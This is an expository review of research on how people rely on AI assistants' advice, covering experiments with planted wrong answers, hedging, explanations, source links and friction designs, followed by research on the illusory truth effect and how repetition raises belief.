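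When people consulted an AI that was wrong, they adopted its answer in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave classify as cognitive surrender. That label assumes people didn't think the answer through. But it applies both to someone who worked through the AI's explanation and found it convincing and to someone who copied the answer without reading further. To tell them apart, researchers would need to observe how people checked the AI's answer, for example by recording how long they spent on the explanation or asking them to justify their choice.

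### When access to the AI raises accuracy

The first experiment's figures show how good an AI must be before having it helps on average. If *a* is the share of questions on which the AI is right, average accuracy with access is 71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*). This is higher than the 45.8% that people achieved alone when

*a* > (45.8 − 31.5) ÷ (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 ÷ 39.5 ≈ 0.36

So access to the AI raises average accuracy when the AI is right more than about 36% of the time. The break-even point is below 50% because correct AI answers raised accuracy by about 25 points, while wrong ones lowered it by only about 14. Wrong AI answers could not lower the accuracy of people who would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway.

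The same calculation for the third experiment gives a different result for motivated people.

| Group | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People who try harder get more answers right on their own, so they can lose more by following wrong advice and need a more accurate AI to benefit. The figures for the third experiment are rough because the column without AI is based on only one puzzle per person.

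The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way however accurate the AI was. In these experiments, the AI was right about half the time. If it were right 95% of the time, people might consult it more and question it less, so they would gain more from its right answers and lose more from each wrong one. If they noticed that an AI was usually wrong, they might stop using it. The AI's errors in these experiments were also all of one kind. An AI that failed on questions people find easy would turn more of their right answers into wrong ones and would have a higher break-even point.

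For puzzles like these, most people would now use an AI whose accuracy is well above the break-even point. By the formula, an AI that was right 90% of the time would raise average accuracy from about 46% to 67%, while someone who copied all its answers would get 90%. By that standard, people in the experiment relied on the AI too little, because they did not open the chat on nearly half of the questions.

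However, a gain in accuracy does not show how autonomous people are. Two people could both score 67% with an assistant's help, one by accepting whatever it writes and the other by checking the kinds of answer it tends to get wrong. Their scores measure how well they did with that assistant, but autonomy also concerns what they would do with a different one.

### Whether people notice a bad adviser

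Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people adjust to an adviser's quality. Students first answered 30 two-choice questions that many people get wrong, mostly on physics and probability. Each then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model no longer available. The researchers instructed it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. Depending on the student, it argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer.

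When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% accepted the adviser's final argument if it had always been right, and 61% did if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%, so four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference. These percentages are high partly because the researchers chose a final question that the student had been very unsure about. They estimated that about 40% of students would have changed their answers by chance.

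In a later experiment with 420 students, the final question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. When students had received feedback on the earlier questions, 67% followed an adviser with a perfect record and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

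So feedback protected students from a bad adviser but made them more likely to follow a good one when it was wrong. After seeing that the good adviser was reliable, two thirds of students gave up a correct answer they had felt nearly certain of. If the same happens outside the laboratory, people may catch a smaller share of models' errors as models improve and make fewer of them.

Even without feedback, students could resist some wrong advice. On the earlier questions in that condition, where they had mostly felt sure of their answers, an adviser that was always right changed their minds in 83% of disagreements, and one that was always wrong did so in 53%. Jones and colleagues think students' knowledge of the subject helped them spot some false arguments. Students did not learn to distrust the adviser, since it changed their minds about as often from one question to the next. Their trust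 was high at the start and fell only when they saw evidence of errors.

In a comparison that included feedback, students accepted a language model's advice 83% of the time and another participant's advice 65% of the time. This preference may have been reasonable, because a language model probably knows more physics than the average psychology student. It would be harder to defend if the human adviser were a physics teacher.

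### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

Students solving puzzles for course credit have little reason to be careful, so it is important to run experiments with professionals too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

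Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnosis and reasoning, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors given some flawed recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those given only sound ones. If these are averages over all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, then the differences on the three flawed cases were about twice as large as these averages show. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

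The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors given flawed recommendations would have done better without them. The 14-point gap combines the loss of the help that a sound recommendation would have given with any errors that the flawed one led doctors to make. The gap shows that the quality of the advice affected doctors despite their training and professional experience.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial with 72 doctors and the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Doctors could evidently catch more errors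 when shown where to look, but they were then relying on three more models to decide which advice to check.

### Aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them

Another line of research suggests that people trust machines too little. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms clearly outperform human judgement, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues, however, reported in 2019 that under some conditions people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, which they called algorithm appreciation. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) summarises both studies and cites a finding by Castelo and colleagues that aversion is stronger for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that aversion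 is often stronger among experts too.

Two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, help to reconcile these findings. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), which draws on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, argues that people prefer AI only if they think it more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. Co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people are averse to AI when either condition is missing. For most people, a reflection puzzle or physics question meets both conditions, so these experiments probably show deference near its highest. A man who asks about his own tablets may well feel he needs a pharmacist's personal attention, though a question about grapefruit juice can seem purely factual.

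Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer research, covering 76,142 people. They found a slight average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average response to AI would fall at about the 42nd percentile of responses to the human alternative. They also argue that the aversion is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

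People can dislike the idea of a machine adviser and still take its advice once it is on the screen. Much of the research on aversion asks people which source they would prefer, whereas Shaw and Nave observed what people did with an answer they had requested. Dietvorst's participants had also seen the algorithm make mistakes. Students in Jones and colleagues' experiments likewise became more sceptical after seeing errors, but not when the errors stayed hidden. Users of a forecasting program can see its mistakes as soon as the real figures come in, but someone who asks a chatbot about history or medicine may never learn that the answer was wrong, in which case nothing triggers the aversion.

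### Bias or sensible habit

Nobody can check everything, and a person who follows a usually reliable tool without checking will often be right to do so. Checking is worthwhile when

chance that the answer is wrong × chance that a check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of the check

In the flight simulator, about 6% of the aid's instructions were wrong, and a look at the gauges would reveal almost all of these. Checking was therefore worthwhile if obeying a wrong instruction was more than about 17 times as bad as having to look at the gauges. That may not have been true for a student pressing buttons for course credit while trying to follow a moving target, but it plainly would be for a pilot about to shut down a working engine. Because following the aid equally often can be sensible in one setting and reckless in another, how often people follow it cannot by itself show that they are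 biased.

Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment also had good reason to accept the chatbot's answers. They knew from daily life that chatbots usually solve short puzzles, and they had no reason to suspect that someone had set this one up to fail half the time. The researchers had to plant errors to measure how people respond to them, but this made a habit that serves people well elsewhere look foolish.

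That defence is weaker for the third experiment, in which people with feedback saw their answers marked wrong after taking the AI's advice. A sensible habit of relying on a tool should weaken as the tool's failures add up. These people became more selective, but they still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers. Some had seen only one or two failures by then, which is weak evidence against a tool that has worked for years. The overall rate doesn't distinguish these reasonable cases from those where people kept trusting the AI after four or five failures.

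In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the students without feedback had hardly any evidence about the adviser to ignore. Their trust may have been as reasonable as that of the students with feedback, but it didn't depend on whether the adviser deserved it. The grapefruit man is in a similar position. The extra drug in his blood causes no symptom he would notice right away, and if his muscles ache a month later, he will probably blame the gardening. His habit of asking the assistant may be sensible on average, but he won't be able to tell from his own experience if that changes.

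## Experiments on what makes people defer more or less

Someone who never learns whether an assistant's answers are right has to judge them by how sure they sound, how much they explain and whether they link to sources. Researchers can change these features and count how often people accept the answer. In many of these experiments, they prepare the answers in advance and make half of them wrong, so a person who accepted every answer would be right only half the time.

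### How sure the answer sounds

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, changed only the opening words of AI answers. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions online, using any resources they liked. Some worked without AI. The rest saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four of which were right. Half of these answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" for one group, and with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like" for another.

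People who saw the AI's answers without hedges gave the same answer 80.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% for people without AI. First-person hedges lowered agreement to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Because the AI was right on exactly half of the questions, acceptance of its right answers equals agreement plus accuracy minus 50 points, and acceptance of its wrong answers equals agreement minus accuracy plus 50 points. By this calculation, hedging cut acceptance of wrong answers from about 67% to 52%, while acceptance of right ones stayed at about 95% or higher. These results are approximate because the averages come from a statistical model, but Kim and colleagues also trace the gain in accuracy to fewer accepted errors in a separate analysis.

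Although the researchers placed the hedges at random, the hedges had an effect mainly when the answer was wrong, probably because they prompted people to check elsewhere. Participants reported searching the web for 34% of the answers with first-person hedges and 23% of the unhedged ones, and a search tends to confirm a right answer and expose a wrong one.

Impersonal hedges lowered agreement only to 77.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. But this doesn't establish that first-person wording matters, because within the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, a larger gap than in the first-person group. Neither kind of hedge detectably added time overall, but first-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

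The exact wording of an answer can greatly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began with the more neutral "I would answer it's", so a mild assurance may make people warier than none. However, the percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase.

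Hedges would be most useful if they appeared when the model was likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, with the confidence of people who read the answer. Their 301 participants estimated the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o were right. The researchers then paired each right answer with each wrong one and counted how often the right one had received the higher confidence, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. It happened in 75% to 78% of pairs for the models' internal confidence and in about 60% for people who read ordinary explanations. The explanations therefore gave readers much less information about which answers were right than the internal probabilities contained.

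In a second experiment, the models' answers said that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and Steyvers and colleagues analysed the cases in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence. People who read the matched wording were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they were no more accurate when they had to choose an answer themselves. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants kept the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions. People in the hedging experiment could search the web when a hedge made them doubt an answer. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had only their own knowledge, so learning that an answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one.

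### Explanations, length and sources

Some of the researchers who ran the hedging experiment later tested how explanations and links to sources affect deference. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight trivia questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a fictional assistant called Theta. Some replies included a paragraph of explanation written by ChatGPT, some included three links to sources, some included both, and some included neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

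| Theta's reply | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation or links, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both, by 11 points for right answers and about 5 for wrong ones. Adding only links raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The links also added about 11 seconds per question when Theta was right and 30 when it was wrong.

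Links had this effect even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though this may be because careful people open more links. The links were all real and mostly accurate. Fake or irrelevant ones might only make a wrong answer look better supported.

In this experiment, adding an explanation to the links raised participants' accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. Adding one therefore improves accuracy overall if the assistant is right more than 8.7 ÷ (6.5 + 8.7) ≈ 57% of the time. Current assistants easily exceed that on ordinary factual questions, so removing explanations to prevent overreliance would probably leave most users with more wrong answers.

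Explanations can also raise confidence just by being longer. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) with short ones (24 to 34 words) and with replies that gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in the longer versions but no better at judging them. In the pairing test they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

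Sometimes an explanation reveals that an answer is wrong. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory replies and 83% of the other wrong replies with explanations. ChatGPT produced the contradictions by accident, and on only three questions, so something else about those questions might explain the difference.

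Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, planted contradictions in both right and wrong replies and showed the replies to 604 people. Agreement was 85% for consistent replies and 62% for contradictory ones. Many people evidently noticed the contradictions, though most still agreed with the answer. In this design a contradiction did not indicate whether the answer was right, so people who rejected contradictory replies would have rejected right answers as well as wrong ones.

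### Visible reasoning, personas and clarifying questions

Many assistants now display reasoning steps before their answer, or a smaller model's summary of those steps. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that phrases such as "I initially assume X" make a program look like a thinker, and so like something a person could hand a judgement over to. The paper offers a conceptual argument, not an experiment, and says that visible steps need not increase deference.

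The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), in which 192 participants answered eight medical questions with help from the same GPT-4o-mini answers. One group also saw a diagram that split each answer into a central claim and separate arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty score for each. This group opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw only the plain answer, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They agreed with the AI about as often and were about as accurate. One of them did not check because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". The diagram added scores and counter-arguments as well as reasoning steps, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of showing reasoning alone.

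Another group saw the same answers with the more uncertain words shaded red. The shading was meant to signal doubt, but it raised agreement from 67% to 73%, with an increase of about six points for both right and wrong answers. Perhaps the unshaded words looked verified.

Presenting language models as machines, tools or companions had little effect on people's overall agreement with them. Chen and colleagues showed people videos of under five minutes that presented the models in one of these ways. In both of their experiments, the first with 470 people, those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. But in the second experiment, overall agreement with Theta was between 74% and 77% in every group, including people who had seen no video. The machine video made people more sensitive to contradictions, lowering agreement with contradictory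 replies to 57%. All groups read the same replies, so the experiment doesn't test an assistant that talks like a friend.

Clarifying questions changed what people accepted. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people judge plans for everyday tasks against a list of requirements. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and tailored the plan to the answers. Each person saw three plans, two of which broke a requirement. In one example, the assistant asks whether the user wants to install a smart lock without help, respects the choice, and then recommends a lock that takes two weeks to arrive when the requirements allow only one week.

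People who had answered questions accepted more plans unchanged than the other group did, both sound ones (76% compared with 61%) and faulty ones (52% compared with 39%). They also spent less time reading each plan (55 seconds instead of 81) and were more satisfied. When the error was in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about, 60% accepted the plan, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere.

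Accepting more of the sound plans was partly a benefit, because the plans suited people better and people asked for fewer changes to match their tastes. But this makes the other result harder to interpret. People may have checked less because the assistant had asked them something, or because the plan visibly followed their wishes. Both groups had about the same general trust in the assistant.

### Whether people mistake polish for competence

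A common explanation for these results is that people take fluency and detail as signs of competence. The finding on length fits this explanation, since the extra words raised confidence without helping anyone spot errors. Other results fit less well. Theta's explanations were fluent, but they also supplied facts, and a reader who finds those facts plausible has some reason to believe the conclusion.

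Even wording is hard to vary without changing the content. When Steyvers and colleagues told a model to sound unsure, its arguments changed too. On a physics question about two carts that stick together after colliding, the unsure version included a mistaken concern that the carts might move in different directions. The hedging experiment kept the rest of each answer identical, but it tested stated doubt, not fluency. A better test of fluency would give two groups the same claims and evidence, one group in smooth prose and the other in clumsy prose. Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process without changing what it says.

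Detailed advice can also affect people's confidence in themselves. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. The researchers had removed one key step from the AI's advice. In an experiment with 300 people, those randomly assigned to receive advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but failed to check it thoroughly and missed key information. Some of the extra confidence may have been deserved, because most of the advice was useful, but people can't tell from a long list of sensible steps alone that one is missing.

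### Measures meant to restore judgement

Users can ignore a hedge or a link, so designers can instead add friction, a step that users must complete before they can accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs in 2021 under the name "cognitive forcing". According to Zheng and colleagues, such work shows that making people deliberate can reduce overreliance, but that people rate these designs less favourably.

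One form of friction is to make people answer before they see the AI's answer. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets did this, and they mostly kept their own answers, right or wrong. Answering first may have made them stubborn, but this can't be established without a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first. Answering first also doesn't always protect people, since an adviser still argued many of Jones and colleagues' students out of a correct answer.

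Answering first also takes time. In the hedging experiment, people without AI spent about 1.6 minutes on each question, and nearly all of them searched the web. Requiring that much work before every AI answer would remove much of the reason to ask an assistant.

Forced delays are less of a burden, but there is little evidence that they help. Everyone in the clarifying-question experiment had to wait at least 20 seconds before judging a plan, and they still accepted between 39% and 52% of the faulty plans. On average they took far longer than 20 seconds, so the delay would have made no difference to many of them. Only a comparison with people who could proceed at once would show whether it helped the rest. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people without a time limit followed about as many wrong answers as people with one, which also suggests that extra time does little by itself.

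A warning is the easiest way to prompt people to reflect. Colombatto and colleagues told all their participants that AI systems can make mistakes and to consider checking important information, but people still missed mistakes. A general feeling of doubt may not be enough. Zheng and colleagues explained each planted error afterwards and asked people whether they had noticed it. People had accepted the faulty paragraph 92% of the time when they had noticed nothing, 90% when they had suspected a problem, and 24% when they had identified the error. Some may have claimed in hindsight to have noticed an error, but vague suspicion seems to have made almost no difference.

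This suggests that a prompt should direct people to make a particular comparison, such as checking the delivery date against the deadline. Danry and colleagues reported in 2023 that people were better at judging whether reasoning was logical when an AI framed its explanation as a question instead of stating it. They had to recognise sound claims as well as flawed ones, so they could not have improved just by rejecting more. Rewards and feedback also made Shaw and Nave's participants more selective, but users at home rarely get either.

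Another approach is to show people reasons to doubt the answer. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish people who never look at available contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. They propose "reflection machines", which question users about their decisions, and "defeaters", which give reasons against a recommendation. Showing people contrary evidence should help those who would not have looked for it, but it may do little for those who see it and still trust the machine more.

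The diagram in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment partly tests this idea, because it included arguments against the AI's answer. People who saw it accepted 52% of wrong answers and 82% of right ones, almost exactly the same as people who saw only the plain answer. They took about as long and mostly liked the display, but were less confident in their own answers. Theta's links may have reduced acceptance of wrong answers when the diagram did not because the links led to independent pages, whereas the diagram's counter-arguments came from the same kind of model as the answer.

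User satisfaction is a poor guide to which designs help people avoid errors. Clarifying questions pleased people but led them to accept more errors. First-person hedges reduced errors, but people were less willing to use a system that hedged. A company that chose designs by user ratings would tend to keep the questions and drop the hedges.

### From a few questions to daily use

Most of these participants saw between three and eight answers, and the rest saw 40, while someone who uses an assistant every day sees thousands. A hedge that sends a person to a search engine the first time may go unread by the hundredth. People may learn to click through reflection prompts as they do with cookie notices, or switch to an assistant that doesn't interrupt them. As assistants become more accurate, a larger share of the interruptions fall on correct answers. If an assistant is right 98% of the time,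 a prompt on every answer interrupts 49 right answers for each wrong one.

People also check more when someone is watching. In a preliminary study for the Theta experiment, 16 people who thought aloud in front of a researcher opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% for online participants. People may check far less often outside experiments. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see an AI Overview, Google's summary above its search results, click on a link to verify it. If that is typical, links may prevent far fewer errors in daily life than they did in the experiment.

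Long use could also make people more discerning. Regular users can ask follow-up questions, which most of these experiments did not allow, and they sometimes ask about subjects they know well enough to catch mistakes. Their beliefs about AI may also change. Chen and colleagues' second group of participants, nine months after the first, rated the cognitive abilities of language models slightly lower, at 5.2 rather than 5.6 on a seven-point scale. To find out whether long use makes people defer more or less, researchers would have to give people different versions of an assistant for several months and measure how they respond to its errors at the start and the end.

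## Experiments on repetition: how much it raises belief and how fast the effect fades

People who use an AI assistant every day will see some claims many times, in later replies or on web pages written with an assistant's help. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how repetition affects belief, but almost always with statements from experimenters rather than chatbots.

### The standard experiment

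Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino published the first experiment on the illusory truth effect in 1977. Their participants rated the truth of plausible statements that few people could check from memory. Some were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and others were false, such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". *That's just like, your opinion, man* reports that the participants rated more lists two and four weeks later, which mixed repeated statements with new ones, and judged the repeated ones truer. Hassan and Barber add that ratings of the repeated statements rose from one session to the next, and that true and false statements gained about equally.

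In most later experiments, people first read statements while doing something other than judging their truth, such as sorting them by topic. Then, either immediately or up to several weeks later, they rate the truth of a mix of old and new statements. The effect is the average rating of the old statements minus that of the new ones.

*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* describes an experiment that used response times to study what repetition does. People read repeated items faster, leaned towards answering "true", and seemed to gather support for that answer more quickly. The contrast with new statements also matters. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, which describes an open collection of data from such experiments, cites a finding that the effect occurs reliably only when people judge easy and difficult material together. Someone who sees only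 repeated statements may not notice that any of them feels unusually easy.

### How large the effect is

Across the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, repetition raised truth ratings by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow a bell curve, an increase of that size would move a statement from the middle of the new ones to roughly the 64th percentile. A randomly chosen repeated statement would be rated higher than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

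The average was 0.57 before Ye and colleagues corrected for small-study effects. Results from small studies vary more by chance, and researchers are more likely to publish the striking ones, which inflates a simple average. The correction estimates what a very precise study would find. Ye and colleagues also left out experiments in which people saw a statement several times before rating it, so 0.37 is the effect of one earlier reading.

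The effect varies a good deal between kinds of study. The figures in this table, except those in the first row, come from a revised draft in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), and the published figures may differ slightly.

| Studies | Effect in standard deviations | Where a middling statement ends up |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.37 | 64th percentile |
| People only read or heard the statements at first | 0.47 | 68th |
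| People judged the statements' truth at first | 0.10 | 54th |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 57th |
| Something marked the statements as true | 0.70 | 76th |
| Something marked the statements as false | −0.18 | 43rd |

Repetition had almost no effect on belief among people who judged the truth of each statement when they first read it. A general warning that some statements were false made no detectable difference. The effect was 0.34 in studies that gave such a warning before the first reading and 0.44 in those that did not, a gap that could be due to chance. Many chat windows carry a similarly general warning that AI can make mistakes.

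More specific information about a statement worked better. When researchers told people after the first reading which statements were false, people later rated those statements as less true than new ones, by 0.90 standard deviations. Beginning a statement with words such as "it is unlikely that" reduced the effect of repetition to about zero, but tags that read only "false" did not reliably reduce it. Each of these averages comes from ten or fewer results.

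Repetition only partly explains the effect for statements marked as true. In many of these studies, people learned that a particular speaker always told the truth, which is a good reason to believe that speaker. The comparisons are also between different studies, so other differences may explain some of the gaps. Headlines may show a smaller effect than trivia because people can often tell real news from fake, whereas researchers usually pick trivia that hardly anyone knows.

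### Many repetitions and absurd claims

Hassan and Barber found that repeating a claim makes it seem truer, but that later repetitions add less than the first. They asked people to rate how interesting they found obscure facts, such as that a giraffe's pregnancy lasts 425 days. In the longer of their two experiments, participants saw some facts once and others nine, 18 or 27 times during a session of over an hour. A week later, they rated the truth of old and new facts from 1 to 6. New facts averaged 3.64, facts seen once 4.26, facts seen nine times 4.78 and facts seen 27 times 4.87.

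The first reading therefore produced half of the total gain, and the last 18 produced very little. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of readings adds about the same amount. The analysis included only 57 people's ratings, so it can't show precisely where the gains stop.

Repetition can also make readers trust a speaker less. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who put one sentence about microcredit reducing poverty into a newspaper interview between one and seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less, which offset some of the gain in belief.

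Repetition raises belief even in absurd claims, such as that the earth is a perfect square. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) found the effect at every level of plausibility, though it was largest for statements that people were unsure about. They attribute that difference to how ratings work, not to a mental resistance to implausible claims. For illustration, suppose one earlier reading multiplies the odds that someone calls a statement true by 1.5. If half of people would otherwise call it true, the share rises to 60%. If only 2% would, as with the square earth, the share rises to 3%, and an increase that small is hard to detect.

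Fazio and colleagues conclude that even highly implausible statements become more plausible with enough repetition. This may be true, but if the gains from each further repetition shrink as quickly as they did in Hassan and Barber's experiments, no realistic number of repetitions would persuade most people that the earth is square.

### Whether knowledge protects people

Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants already knew, such as that the leopard is the fastest land animal. To explain this, an earlier team led by Lisa Fazio proposed that people first judge a statement by its fluency, or how easy it feels to process, and consult their knowledge only when that feeling is inconclusive. In the rival model, people first search their memory for a relevant fact and rely on fluency only if they don't find one.

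*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reports that the two models fit the existing data about equally well. New experiments with 324 people, designed to separate the models, favoured the one that puts knowledge first. If that model is right, teaching facts would protect people from repeated falsehoods, because someone who remembers that the cheetah is fastest would not come to believe the leopard claim, however often it was repeated. Under the other model, which puts fluency first, people could have the right fact in memory and never consult it.

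Either model leaves the grapefruit man exposed, because he had no fact in memory that contradicted the several-hours rule.

Repeating a statement can also make its source seem more credible. In the first experiment of *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025), 90 participants saw statements from 40 people, with half of the statements repeated. They rated the repeated statements as truer and the people who made them as more credible. In a second experiment with 65 participants, the extra credibility carried over to new statements by the same people. If this also happens with AI assistants, an assistant that often tells users things they have heard before may lead them to trust its less familiar claims too.

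### How fast the effect fades

The best evidence on how long the effect lasts comes from testing the same people at several intervals. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) had British adults sort 64 trivia statements, half true and half false, by topic. The participants then rated how true 16 of these statements and 16 new ones were on a scale from 1 to 7. They repeated the task a day, a week and a month later, with different statements each time. The analysis included 567 people, 507 of whom were still taking part at the end.

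| Time since first reading | Old statements | New statements | Difference | People who rated old ones higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 75% |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 72% |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 71% |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 61% |

The effect shrank by more than 40% within a day and by about 80% within a month. A difference of 0.14 is equivalent to one rating in seven rising by a single point. After a month the effect was still too large to attribute to chance, but it would rarely change anyone's mind by itself. Henderson and colleagues describe an older experiment that found the effect for false statements after a week but not after one or three months.

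A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues found no such decline. But it mostly compared results across studies that used different statements and tasks, so it could easily have missed a real one. In the draft figures from Ye and colleagues, the effect falls from 0.46 standard deviations with no delay to 0.25 after more than a week, but their statistical checks did not consistently confirm that delay was the reason.

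Hassan and Barber's results suggest slower fading. A week after reading facts once, their participants still rated them 0.5 to 0.6 points higher than new ones on a six-point scale, about twice the difference that Henderson and colleagues found on a seven-point scale. Henderson and colleagues had about ten times as many participants, so their estimate is more precise. The longer task in Hassan and Barber's study, about an hour compared with about 15 minutes, may have left a stronger memory.

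The effect can grow with time if people judged the statements' truth at the first reading. Nadarevic and Erdfelder had participants do this and found no effect ten minutes later but a clear one after a week. According to the *Peer Review File*, other experiments found that an initial truth judgement no longer protected people after two days. People may at first remember their earlier judgement and stick to it, then forget it while the statement still feels familiar.

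Repetition also affects some people more than others, which these averages don't show. De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, collected 108,600 truth judgements in two experiments, each with five sessions over 33 days. They found that these differences between people behaved like a stable trait. A small average shift in belief may therefore include a larger shift among the most susceptible people.

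The fading of the effect matters less when people keep encountering a claim. Henderson's participants had seen each repeated statement only once before rating it, while the grapefruit man came across his tip three times in ten days. Exposures spread over time also seem to affect belief more than the same number in one session.

### When repetition is good evidence

Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) argue in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* that giving more credit to repeated claims is a rational adaptation to sources that are usually truthful but sometimes make mistakes. Repetition can help with such sources. For example, if a colleague who occasionally misreads a pressure gauge checks it twice and reports the same figure both times, the second report makes it less likely that the first was a misreading. If a source never made mistakes, hearing a claim once would be enough, and if it mostly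 told falsehoods, hearing the claim again would be no reason to believe it.

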